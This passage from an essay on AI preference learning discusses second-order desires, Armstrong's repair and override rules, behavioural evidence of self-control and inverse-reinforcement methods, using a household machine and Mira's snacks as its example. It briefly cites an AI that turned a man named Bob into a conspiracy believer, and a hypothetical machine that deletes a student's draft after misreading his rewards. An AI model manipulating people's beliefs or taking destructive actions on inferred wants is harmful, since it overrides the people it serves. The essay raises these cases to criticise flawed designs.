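Frankfurt wanted to explain free will and what makes someone a person. He didn't claim that second-order volitions show what is good for people. He noted that they need not express a moral view, and that a person may form them capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. Still, he thought they were very important. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) said that people who take themselves seriously are "not prepared to accept" themselves just as they come, and want their choices and feelings to make sense.

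Muehlhauser and Helm brought the idea into machine ethics with three examples. Mary wants cake and wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. After a brain injury, Ryan no longer desires his wife but wishes he did. Muehlhauser and Helm used these cases as a step towards full extrapolation, but a designer could stop there and give Mary's wish not to want cake priority over her desire for it.

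### Rankings of rankings

Richard Jeffrey gave second-order desires a notation in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). His smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but would prefer to have the opposite preference:

$$\text{smoke} \succ \text{abstain}, \qquad (\text{abstain} \succ \text{smoke}) \succ (\text{smoke} \succ \text{abstain}).$$

The first-order and second-order preferences don't contradict each other, because the first compares two acts and the second compares two states of mind. A third-order preference would compare two second-order ones.

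In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen proposed ranking whole rankings. The boy who took the small apple could rank the two apples by what he would enjoy, by his overall welfare including his sympathy for his friend, or by what he actually chooses. He can then rank these rankings, for instance by how moral they are. This can express more than Jeffrey's comparison of two preferences, but it requires many more judgments. Three snacks can be ranked in six ways and ten snacks in 3,628,800, and nobody has an opinion about each of those. A machine could infer most of the missing opinions by counting reversed pairs. If Mira would most like to rank fruit above nuts and nuts above crisps, the machine might assume that she would mind a ranking with one pair reversed less than one with all three reversed. The assumption fails if she only cares where crisps come.

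David Lewis also bases his account of value on second-order desires. In *Dispositional theories of value*, he holds that to value a thing is to desire to desire it. He argued from a case like that of the unwilling addict, who desires his high but doesn't value it, and who values being sober, which he doesn't currently desire. If Lewis is right, a machine that satisfied only first-order desires would sometimes give people things they don't value.

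### Armstrong's two rules

Stuart Armstrong proposed two rules for using higher-order desires, and they differ in how much those desires can change.

The extrapolation step in *CEV-inspired models* might be called the *repair rule*. It uses what a person says about her own preferences, or would say if asked, only to resolve her violations of transitivity and independence. It leaves all her other choices unchanged, whatever she thinks of them.

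The *override rule* comes from a later post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*. The machine again starts from revealed preferences, but now "higher order preferences take precedence over all lower order preferences", so a third-order desire can overrule a second-order one. Something counts as a bias only if the person disowns it at some level. Armstrong distinguishes two ways this can happen. A person may disown a factor that affects her choices, such as prejudice or worry, or she may want her choices to have a property they lack, such as consistency from day to day.

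Armstrong tests the override rule on a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers Morgenbesser apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she returns to say there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would rather not choose like this, so they have a second-order preference that options they don't take should not affect their choice. But a guest like Sen's, who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake, also lets the other slices affect her choice. Armstrong thinks she can have a third-order preference that exempts politeness from the second-order one.

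The table compares the two rules. "Independence" here has a broad sense that covers both choices between gambles and choices that change when another option appears.

| Case | Under the repair rule | Under the override rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | The machine supplies the drug, because his choices never conflict | It withholds the drug, because he disowns the craving |
| Willing addict | It supplies the drug | It supplies the drug |
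| Morgenbesser's pie | It asks him to settle the conflict | It ignores the effect of the cherry pie, if he disowns it |
| Second-largest slice | It asks the guest to settle the conflict | It respects her politeness, if she endorses it at the third order |
| Mira's snacks | It asks her only if her choices count as conflicting | It buys fruit, if she disowns her desire for crisps |

The unwilling addict shows what is wrong with the repair rule, which considers people's opinions of their own desires only when their choices conflict. He has told everyone that he wants to stop, but the machine disregards this because he has never managed to. If he sometimes abstained, his choices might conflict, and only then would the machine take his wish into account. A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* found it odd that these opinions came in only at this step, and had expected the preferences people approve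 of to carry much more weight from the start.

Whether the repair rule applies to Mira's choices depends on how the designer describes her options. Two snacks can't form a preference cycle, and if the designer treats "crisps tonight" and "crisps in next week's shopping" as different options, her choices don't conflict and the machine never asks for her opinion. If the designer treats them as the same option, her choices do conflict, and the machine follows her stated opinion.

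The override rule handles the addicts better, and it protects people from having someone else's list of biases imposed on them. If Mira is content with her evening crisps, the machine can't treat them as a failure of self-control just because a psychologist would. But the rule doesn't determine how to remove an influence that a person disowns. Suppose Morgenbesser doesn't want the availability of cherry pie to affect his choice between apple and blueberry. The machine could remove that influence by assuming that cherry is never on the menu, in which case he prefers apple, or that it always is, in which case he prefers blueberry.

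The rule also ignores how strong the desires are. Armstrong considered weighing desires of different orders, since a wish to stop procrastinating is good, but not if fulfilling it would take away too much of someone's imagination. He didn't see how the weighing would work, so he always gave the higher-order desire priority. As a result, a faint wish to be less fond of crisps would override any amount of pleasure in eating them.

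### What keeping crisps out of the house reveals

Mira has said nothing about her desires, but people can reveal what they think of their own desires by what they do. Suppose she orders the kitchen's food for the whole week on Sunday and makes sure there are no crisps. Someone with a single fixed ranking of options would have no reason to do this, because having crisps in the kitchen could only help her or make no difference, since she could always leave them uneaten.

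Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, the defenders of "mindless economics", modelled this kind of choice in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). They give each option two numbers. The number $u$ represents how the person ranks options when she commits herself in advance to just one of them, and $v$ represents how tempting each option is when it is in front of her. The value of a menu $A$ is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

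When she later chooses from the menu, she takes the option with the highest $u + v$. The last term measures how tempting the most tempting option on the menu is, and it is subtracted from the menu's value whether or not she gives in.

Let fruit have $u = 5$ and $v = 0$, and crisps $u = 2$ and $v = 4$. A kitchen with only fruit is worth

$$(5 + 0) - 0 = 5.$$

In a kitchen with both, fruit scores 5 and crisps score 6, so she eats the crisps, and the kitchen is worth

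$$6 - 4 = 2.$$

On Sunday she therefore keeps crisps out of the house, and on any evening when there are some in the house, she eats them. The same pair of functions explains both habits.

If crisps were a little less tempting, with $v = 2.5$, they would score 4.5 and she would eat the fruit. The kitchen with both would then be worth $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$, still less than 5 because resisting takes effort. A machine that watched only her evenings would see her always choose fruit, and might conclude that she wouldn't mind having crisps around.

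The formula doesn't establish that $u$ is Mira's real preference and $v$ a mere impulse. A man might cross the road to avoid a charity collector because he knows he would give if asked. The same numbers fit him, with keeping his money in place of fruit and giving in place of crisps. If $u$ is the real preference, then he really prefers to keep the money, and his generosity is the impulse. Some people would accept that, and others would say that he is running away from the better part of himself. Deciding between these views takes a judgement about the man that can't be inferred from the route he takes.

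Nor does it follow that Mira has a desire about her desires. She might keep crisps out because she gives less weight to immediate pleasure when she plans a week ahead, as in Read and van Leeuwen's explanation of the Amsterdam snack choices. In that case she wants different things on Sunday and in the evening, and she may have no view about which want she would rather have. *Preference over preferences* presents another economic model, which treats the act of choosing as evidence in its own right because someone may value willingly giving up one thing for another, apart from valuing what she ends up with. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes a person who alternates between several preferences, each belonging to a different role or goal, from one whose single preference changes with experience. Mira could be either, and she might identify with all her preferences or only some.

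### People who restrict themselves

In practice, some people do pay to limit their own options, or at least accept limits without compensation. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with a bank in the Philippines and reported the results in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, then offered a random 710 of them a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account had no other advantage over an ordinary one, but 202 people (28%) opened it. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

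In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied phone use among about 2,000 American adults. They gave a random group an app for setting daily limits on their own future screen time. Nobody paid this group to set limits, but over twelve weeks it spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on social media, browsers and YouTube. Using a model fitted to the whole experiment, Allcott and his colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

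These people knew they would spend their savings if they could, so they locked the money away. That is better evidence of a higher-order desire than a remark in a survey, which doesn't bind the person who makes it. It isn't conclusive, because a locked account also protects money from relatives who ask for loans. Turning the account down is weaker evidence that someone has no such desire. The 72% who did so may have been happy with how they saved, or may not have realised that they would spend the money. Allcott and his colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their problems with self-control, so a machine shouldn't conclude that someone who sets no limits approves of everything she does.

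The phone users could have set limits of zero, but on average they cut their use by about a sixth. Most of them seem to want a somewhat weaker desire to look at their phones. If a machine inferred that they disowned the desire entirely, and applied the override rule by blocking their phones altogether, it would go far beyond what they had asked for.

### Do people want to be consistent?

The repair rule relies on people caring enough about consistency to give up a choice for it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky doubted this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 students choices that test independence, the condition that many people violate when the chances of winning £30 or £40 are both cut to a quarter. Each student then read an argument against their choice and could choose again. Few of those who had violated independence changed their minds. On this evidence, a machine that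 repaired their choices to satisfy independence would impose on most of them a principle they had considered and rejected.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reached a more favourable result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They described several axioms, including transitivity and independence, as general rules and let people pick the ones they wanted their decisions to follow. People had reason to pick carefully, because the experimenters might use a chosen rule to make a paid decision for them. The participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule the person had picked, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let the person change the choice, drop the rule or leave both as they were. Many people picked the standard axioms, and many revised their choices to fit them.

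The two experiments differ in what people committed to first. Slovic and Tversky's students chose before they were given the argument for the axiom, and they mostly kept their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects adopted the rule first, and many of them kept it. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from a wish to stand by whatever one has just endorsed. In both experiments, some people regarded a violation as a mistake and were glad to correct it, while others meant it. A machine has to find out which is true of a person before it corrects that person's choices.

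### Why a desire should gain authority from its level

Suppose Mira does wish that she didn't want crisps. She then has two conflicting desires, and a machine that follows the override rule gives priority to the second-order one. In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asked what justifies this priority. He argued that second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Somebody could be a wanton about her second-order desires, and not care which of them won. Going up another level doesn't help, because the same question arises about third-order desires, and there is no top level.

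Frankfurt had foreseen the regress and answered that a person can end it by identifying *decisively* with one of her first-order desires. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can refuse to consider whether he wants to want this, because the question has no point for him. Watson found this answer either lame or self-defeating. If decisiveness only means refusing to go on to higher levels, stopping there is arbitrary. If it means something more, the commitment gives the desire its authority and the levels contribute nothing to it. A person can commit herself to a course of action directly, without first forming an opinion of her desires.

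According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on personal autonomy, Frankfurt later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no "restlessness or resistance" towards them. This stops the regress, since a person can be satisfied without forming any further desire. But satisfaction has a serious weakness as a standard for a machine, because Bob, the man whom an AI system turned into a believer in conspiracy theories, feels no resistance to his new interests. Other philosophers stop the regress by looking at how a person acquired a desire. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls their approach procedural, and contrasts it with the structural approach of Frankfurt and others. A procedural test might detect what happened to Bob, but it requires a standard for which histories are acceptable.

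Watson himself distinguishes between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see nothing in favour of doing so, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. Watson suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. When she judges that an action is worth doing, she usually comes to want her desire to do it to prevail. So second-order volitions tend to accompany a person's values, but their authority comes from those values.

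If Watson is right, the override rule will often give the correct answer for the wrong reason, and it will give the wrong answer when a higher-order desire doesn't come from anything the person values. He describes people whose upbringing has left them with an aversion to divorce, although they see no justification for staying married. Mira's wish not to want crisps could be like this. Perhaps her mother disapproved of crisps and Mira still feels guilty about eating them, but if she thought about it calmly she would see nothing wrong with a few after work. Watson's test gives a better answer in this case, but it is hard to apply. He admits that the difference between valuing and desiring is not easy to draw in terms of behaviour, that a strong desire can temporarily affect what a person judges to be good, and that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a worked-out conception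 of a good life.

*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences do not trump first-order ones, and that they bear on an action only to the extent that the action changes or maintains a first-order preference. On this view, Mira's wish gives the machine a reason to help her lose her taste for crisps, but no reason to refuse her crisps tonight.

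That distinction is useful, but it is hard to maintain for a household machine. In the phone experiment, Allcott and his colleagues paid another group to cut their screen time for three weeks, and the group kept using their phones less after the payments ended. What someone does this month affects what she will want next month. If the machine stops buying crisps, it denies Mira a snack but also weakens her habit, and her wish is a reason to weaken the habit.

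A desire that someone disowns may still be part of who she is. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, imagines a husband who firmly believes that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously, so he has to remind himself to consider her before he makes plans. She may appreciate the effort and still reasonably wish that it weren't necessary. His careful judgement and his unreflective reactions both belong to him, and the reactions matter a great deal in love and friendship. Scanlon is discussing how people judge one another, not what would satisfy them, but his example still counts against treating reflective desires as the whole of a person, as the override rule does whenever they conflict with unreflective ones.

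### When the impulse is better than the principle

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and his conscience torments him. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, he can't do it, and he lies to protect his friend. Afterwards he despises himself for being weak.

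In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described the case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who acknowledged that mass murder was sickening work and praised his men for overcoming their revulsion. Both regarded their humane feelings as a weakness, but only Huck gave in to them.

Huck's contempt for his own sympathy is a higher-order attitude, so a machine that followed the override rule on his behalf would count the sympathy as a bias and hand Jim over. A machine that followed the repair rule would do better. Huck's choices involve no cycle, so it would not interfere with his decision to protect Jim.

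A defender of the override rule could reply that the machine has correctly identified what Huck wants, and that the harm to Jim raises a separate question about whether anyone should help Huck get it. Nomy Arpaly's account of the case in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) makes the first claim hard to accept. She argues that Huck's time with Jim has made him see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words, and that he protects Jim because of it. In her view, Huck's action shows what he cares about better than his opinion of the action does. If so, the machine has misidentified what Huck wants as well as harmed Jim.

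Another possible reply is that Huck's opinion depends on false beliefs about slavery and would change if he knew better. This is probably true, but a machine that acted on it would be extrapolating. The override rule appealed to designers partly because it seemed to make extrapolation unnecessary.

Higher-order desires can also be impossible to live by, even when they aren't wicked. The commenter who wanted approved preferences to carry more weight also noted that people's ideals are often remote from their daily lives, so the self someone approves of might be completely unrealistic and "not what they'd actually want". Mira may admire people who get up at five, run before breakfast and never snack, but if the machine made her live that way, she might be miserable within a week. Another reader objected that what people do is a poor guide to what they want, since humans sometimes vomit and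 nobody would infer that the future must be full of vomit. The first commenter answered that someone doesn't actually want an ideal if she would stop endorsing it once she found out what it involved.

A machine can partly check this, unlike a judgement about ideal reflection. It could offer Mira one week without snacks and see whether she asks for another. If she drops the plan, the machine would have to work out whether the plan was bad or she gave in to temptation. Whether or not she continues, it would at least learn what her ideal is like in practice.

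### Where there is no higher-order desire, or several

When people have no opinion of their desires, the override rule sensibly defaults to their revealed preferences, so the machine would supply the wanton with his drug. The rule has no default for people whose higher-order desires conflict. Mira may wish she were more disciplined about food and also wish she were more relaxed about it. Frankfurt thought that someone with an unresolved conflict of this kind is in danger of having no second-order volition, because she has no preference about which desire prevails.

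A third-order desire could resolve the conflict if she has one. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, describes John, a smoker who prefers not to prefer smoking. On reflection, John also favours this preference over his preference for smoking. That third-order judgement confirms the second-order one and puts more pressure on him to quit. Stanovich thinks that three levels above ordinary preferences is a realistic limit for most people, and Armstrong's rule stops at the same point.

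Limiting how many levels of desire a machine considers does no harm when each level confirms the one below, as John's do. When the levels disagree, the limit can change the result. The guest's ordinary preference is for the second-largest slice. Her second-order preference for independence counts against that choice, but her third-order preference for politeness counts in favor of it, so a machine that stopped at the second order would give her the wrong slice. Most guests have never formed the third-order preference, because they have never thought about independence. Armstrong hopes for an AI that could come up with the cake example without help and correctly work out that people would endorse the polite choice, which goes far beyond giving priority to desires they already have.

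### Questions that steer the answer

If Mira has no settled opinion of her desires, she may form one when the machine asks. She could honestly answer no to both "Do you want to be ruled by cravings?", which would count against her desire for crisps, and "Do you want to feel guilty about a snack?", which would count against her guilt. The choice of question matters more under the override rule than in an ordinary survey, because a single answer can cancel years of choices. If fruit were easier to supply than crisps, the machine would also have a reason to ask only the first question.

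Armstrong recognised the danger and suggested that the machine rely on evidence it can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, to work out what her preferences *were*. But a year of behaviour, including what she happened to say, may contain little about her higher-order desires. He considered adding the ones she would have endorsed during that year if someone had asked, but saw that this brings the problem back, because the machine would choose the imaginary questions. He concluded that the machine should be conservative and stay close to the higher-order desires that people feel most strongly about.

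Unprompted requests are safer evidence, particularly if they require some sacrifice. If Mira tells the machine on several Sundays, without being asked, to keep crisps out of the house, it has good reason to comply. It must then decide what to do when she changes her mind at ten on Tuesday night. In the phone experiment, changes people made to their own limits took effect the next day. With a similar delay, Mira could have her crisps on Wednesday if she still wanted them.

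## Other ways to repair the inference

Mira may have no settled opinion about what she wants, or only one that she formed when the household machine asked. The machine then needs another way to decide whether her evening crisps or her Sunday fruit reflects what she wants. Researchers have proposed building people's known errors into the choice procedure, looking for real preferences in one part of the brain, keeping only the choices that never conflict, and combining several kinds of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine can't separate wants from errors using behaviour alone, so each proposal relies on a further assumption.

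### Building in known errors

The noisy-choice model treats all errors as chance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead modelled people who err in predictable ways. A person in their model can have false beliefs, and she values a reward that is $d$ days away at

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value, where $k$ measures her impatience. With $k = 1$, she takes £100 today over £110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's £110 is worth only £55 to her now. But she prefers £110 in 31 days (worth £3.44 now) to £100 in 30 days (worth £3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the £100.

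Their program takes a person's walk through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, and calculates how well many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise explain it. A man who takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way probably didn't foresee the temptation. A woman who takes a longer route to the café may have foreseen it and avoided the doughnut shop, or she may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

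In one test, a person eats doughnuts on two walks and reaches the café by the longer route on a third. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and attributes the detour to chance. The program gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error is seven points either way, which includes an even split. The participants clearly didn't just count visits, but the result doesn't show that most people would infer a preference for the café.

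This approach deals with false beliefs and reversals over time. A designer who applied it to Mira would probably conclude that she prefers fruit but finds crisps hard to resist when they are in front of her. That conclusion depends on the designer's decision to count impatience as an error rather than part of what she wants. Human judges may make the same assumption, so their agreement doesn't justify it. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

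An error that the designer understands can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a hole lies near two rewards. A rational walker keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the walk reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds a similar benefit in decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. If rain is almost certain, everyone takes an umbrella, so the choice reveals little about any one person. If Mira takes hers when the chance of rain is 30% but not when it is 20%, a machine can infer that getting wet is between 2.3 and 4 times as bad for her as carrying an umbrella for nothing.

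### Learning the errors from data

A designer who builds in the wrong assumption about how people err can do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because the student underestimated the work. A machine designed to attribute this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

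Shah and colleagues tried to have a machine learn the errors instead. They trained a neural network to predict what a person would do, errors included, given a map and a set of rewards. In one version, they trained the network on tasks with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour on other tasks. The second version, which used no known rewards, started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Both versions assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and the second also assumes that they plan fairly well.

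The test subjects were twelve simulated people moving through small mazes. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half had random noise added to their choices. The table shows the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve. It also shows how often each method predicted moves in mazes with new walls for the simulated person who made no errors.

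| Method | Possible reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67% | 61% |
| Assume noisy choice | 80% | 60% |
| Learn errors, some rewards known | 90% | 62% |
| Learn errors, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learn errors, with no such starting point | 3% | 72% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best, but its inferred rewards were the worst in the table, and almost worthless. Without the assumption that people plan fairly well, the network separated wants from errors in a way that fitted the behaviour but had little to do with what the simulated people wanted.

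Learning also reduced accuracy, because the network planned only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-perfect choice, the rewards inferred for the error-free person were worth 98% of the maximum, against about 87% with the learned planners. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning, and recommended a mixture of learning and known biases. Their full results are more favorable to learning than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner did very well for most of the people without noise, but it scored as little as 9% for some of the noisy ones and averaged 72%. All of these results come from simulations, and real people may err differently in different tasks.

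Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters how much a slightly wrong model can distort the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the distortion can be severe. For any record of actions that vary continuously, such as how hard somebody presses a pedal, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose real reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person is contrived, however, because her behaviour departs sharply from the model only at the precise actions that the machine happened to record.

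Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the person's true reward function, $\tilde\theta$ the machine's estimate of them, and $D$ a measure of how far her behaviour differs on average from the model of her. Then, on a certain condition,

$$\text{average of } \|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \ \leq\ \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant, so halving the fault in the model halves the limit on the error. The condition is roughly that making crisps more rewarding never turns somebody who already prefers crisps towards fruit. Many realistic errors seem to satisfy it, although Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that doesn't.

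They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, its estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. The researchers could measure this because they knew where the landing pad was. In Mira's case, nobody can measure $D$ without already knowing what she wants. The guarantee also assumes that only one reward function fits the evidence, so it doesn't help with a fire that has never happened.

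Designers can now start from systems that have already learned a lot about how people behave. The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang showed that such a system can predict a person's choices well from a few earlier ones, but the inferred rewards can be worthless even when the predictions are good. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with one kind of error, the mistakes of a person who is still improving, but in general its method recovers only part of her ranking.

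### A rational part of the mind

Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to find a consistent utility function in the brain's deliberate system, which habit sometimes overrules. They pointed to primate neurons whose firing rates track the expected value of each available action. They wanted neuroscientists to predict when habit takes over, so that a machine could discount those choices. Nielsen and Jensen, by contrast, had treated inconsistent choices as random slips. If this approach of predicting habit worked, it would deal with many inconsistent choices by using evidence from the brain to separate wants from errors.

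Their own survey of the research gives reasons for doubt. The brain keeps adjusting the values in both systems as it learns, and it often represents value relative to a reference point, such as whether a person thinks she already owns the thing. Deliberate choices aren't reliably consistent either. The Amsterdam employees chose their snacks a week ahead, when deliberation should have the most influence, but appetite still affected their choices.

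Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise a more basic objection to economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. In their view, these economists picture a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists study the shell in detail, but they take the agent's rationality "as given" and never explain its psychology.

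One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students said how much money they would choose over a mug, and the median was $3.12. Others received a mug and said how much they would sell it for, and the median was $7.12. Being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no correct price underlying the students' answers.

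Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When several companies sell the same electricity and a household picks a more expensive tariff, an economist can safely say that the household would rather have paid less. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no such objective ranking for crisps and fruit.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner agent. It argues that economists need only structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, and not the rationality of a reasoning process. This seems a fair answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent. But structural rationality doesn't help the household machine much, since always wanting crisps is as coherent as always wanting fruit.

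The objection applies less to Muehlhauser and Helm than to the economists, because they propose to look for the consistent values and might find none. If neuroscientists did find them, someone would still have to explain why the values of Mira's deliberate system should count as hers, and answering that she would endorse them on reflection would again rely on extrapolation.

### Choices that never conflict

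The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid asking which choices show the real person. They respect people's choices where the choices agree and accept the ambiguity that remains. In their framework, a choice situation consists of a menu $X$ and a condition $d$, such as the time of the choice or the wording of the question. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options that a person is willing to choose in that situation. Then $x$ is *unambiguously chosen* over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if

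$$y \notin C(X,d) \ \text{ for every situation } (X,d) \text{ in which } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both on the menu.}$$

In words, she never chooses $y$ when she could have $x$.

Somebody has to decide which features belong to the option and which to the condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that another person chooses for Mira. A red car is still red if somebody else picks it, so colour belongs to the option. "Chosen by Mira on a Sunday" stops being true when the machine chooses, so the day of her choice belongs to the condition. This test suits a household machine well, since its job is to choose for her.

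Mira has taken fruit when she could have had crisps, and crisps when she could have had fruit. Neither is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the machine can't use the criterion to decide between them. Leaving out her Sundays would make no difference, because she took fruit on two of the ten evenings. Even one evening of fruit in a year of crisps would leave the two unranked. The criterion does help with options she never takes. If there was also celery in the kitchen on all fourteen occasions, both crisps and fruit are unambiguously chosen over celery, and the machine can stop buying it.

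The relation $P^*$ cannot contain a cycle. Suppose Mira unambiguously chose crisps over nuts, nuts over fruit, and fruit over crisps. Offered all three, she could never take nuts, because crisps are there, nor fruit, because nuts are there, nor crisps, because fruit is there. But she has to take something, so the cycle is impossible. The proof assumes that the designer knows what she would choose from every finite menu. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other criterion that settles more comparisons must sometimes overrule a choice she made.

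The more inconsistent a person is, the less often the criterion gives an answer. Suppose the most Mira will pay for a keyboard can vary from £16 to £56, depending on an irrelevant number. The machine can conclude that she prefers the keyboard to £10 and prefers £60 to the keyboard, but it can't conclude anything about amounts between £16 and £56. If the number moved her price by only a pound, the criterion would give an answer for almost every comparison.

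Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with following the choice a person usually makes and ignoring rare exceptions. Any count of situations depends on how the designer divides them up, and the person may choose best in a rare situation, for instance because somebody has explained the options clearly.

Choices that never conflict can still be wrong. If Mira avoids fruit on all fourteen occasions because she falsely believes it gives her a rash, she unambiguously chooses crisps over fruit. Bernheim and Rangel deal with such cases by excluding any choice that the person made while misunderstanding her options, and they allow psychology and brain research as evidence of the misunderstanding. Suppose a man chooses one option after hearing the alternatives described and another when he has to read part of the description in a dark room. The choice he made after listening is the better guide. Bernheim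 and Rangel also argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards in the presence of cues associated with the drug, so an economist should rely on what addicts choose when those cues are absent.

Excluding suspect choices often leaves little evidence of what a person prefers. If all of Mira's choices depended on her false belief, all of them would be excluded. Bernheim and Rangel suggest filling such gaps with the choices of similar people who understand their options, and accept that this is paternalism. It is also not obvious that Mira's evening choices are suspect. Craving a snack is different from misunderstanding what it is, and some people would say that she appreciates crisps properly only when they are in front of her.

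The machine could ask her which of her choices to follow, but her answer might depend on whether she is asked on a Sunday, at a distance from the evenings, or in the evening with the crisps in view. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer is itself a choice made under particular conditions, and that asking which answer to trust starts a series of questions with no natural end. Any rule that gives priority to what a person endorses has the same problem.

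### Regret, surprise and bad lying

Armstrong has looked for further evidence in how people react. Surprise helps separate beliefs from wants. If Alice calls Bob's bet and is astonished to lose, she presumably expected to win, so a machine can infer from her call that she wanted the money. Regret suggests that a choice was a mistake by the person's own standards. A designer who uses either sign has to assume what it means, and the assumption can be wrong. For example, people regret sensible gambles that turned out badly.

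Armstrong's most unusual proposal is to use bad lying as evidence of people's values. People who claim values they don't hold often hesitate or grimace, much as they do when they lie about facts. He finds this puzzling, because nobody could check a claim about values even in principle. He explains it by proposing that people have a model of their own values and use a similar one to interpret others, so their values feel like facts. Researchers could therefore train an AI to detect lies about facts, where they know the truth, and then use it on what people say about their values. This assumes that the two kinds of lying look alike. A commenter raised the more serious difficulty that most people who claim values they don't live by sincerely believe what they say. The AI would not flag someone who thinks of herself as a lover of animals and ignores her own behaviour towards them.

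Combining such signs helps most when they have different causes. Suppose Mira is three times as likely to regret crisps, and three times as likely to complain about them to a friend, if she really prefers fruit. If the two signs are independent, together they multiply the odds that she prefers fruit to crisps by nine. If both come from guilt about her mother's opinion of crisps, the complaint adds almost no evidence.

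Armstrong would gather many judgements of this kind, including people's opinions of their own preferences, weight each by how strongly the person holds it, and combine them into one utility function. This is more flexible than always giving priority to the higher-order desire, because a weak higher-order desire no longer overrides a strong ordinary preference. He concedes that some of his choices about how to combine the judgements are arbitrary. He aims for an adequate result because he doesn't think an optimal one exists.

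### When asking is worth its cost

In Russell's assistance games, a machine that is uncertain about what Mira wants can learn more before it acts. Suppose it has to order one snack for the whole week. The right snack is worth 10 to Mira and the wrong one 0, and the machine assigns a 70% probability to her preferring crisps. Ordering crisps straight away is worth 7 on average. If the machine asks her first, the interruption lowers the value by 1, but it then orders the right snack, so asking is worth 9.

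With $p$ for the probability of the likelier snack and $c$ for the cost of the question, asking is better when

$$10\,(1-p) > c.$$

If asking reduces the value of the outcome by 1, the machine should therefore ask until it is 90% sure, assuming that Mira knows the answer. If she gives the right answer only 80% of the time, asking and then following her answer is worth 8 − 1 = 7, no more than ordering crisps without asking. Waiting can be worthwhile for the same reason. The machine could order for one evening and see what she takes before making the larger decision.

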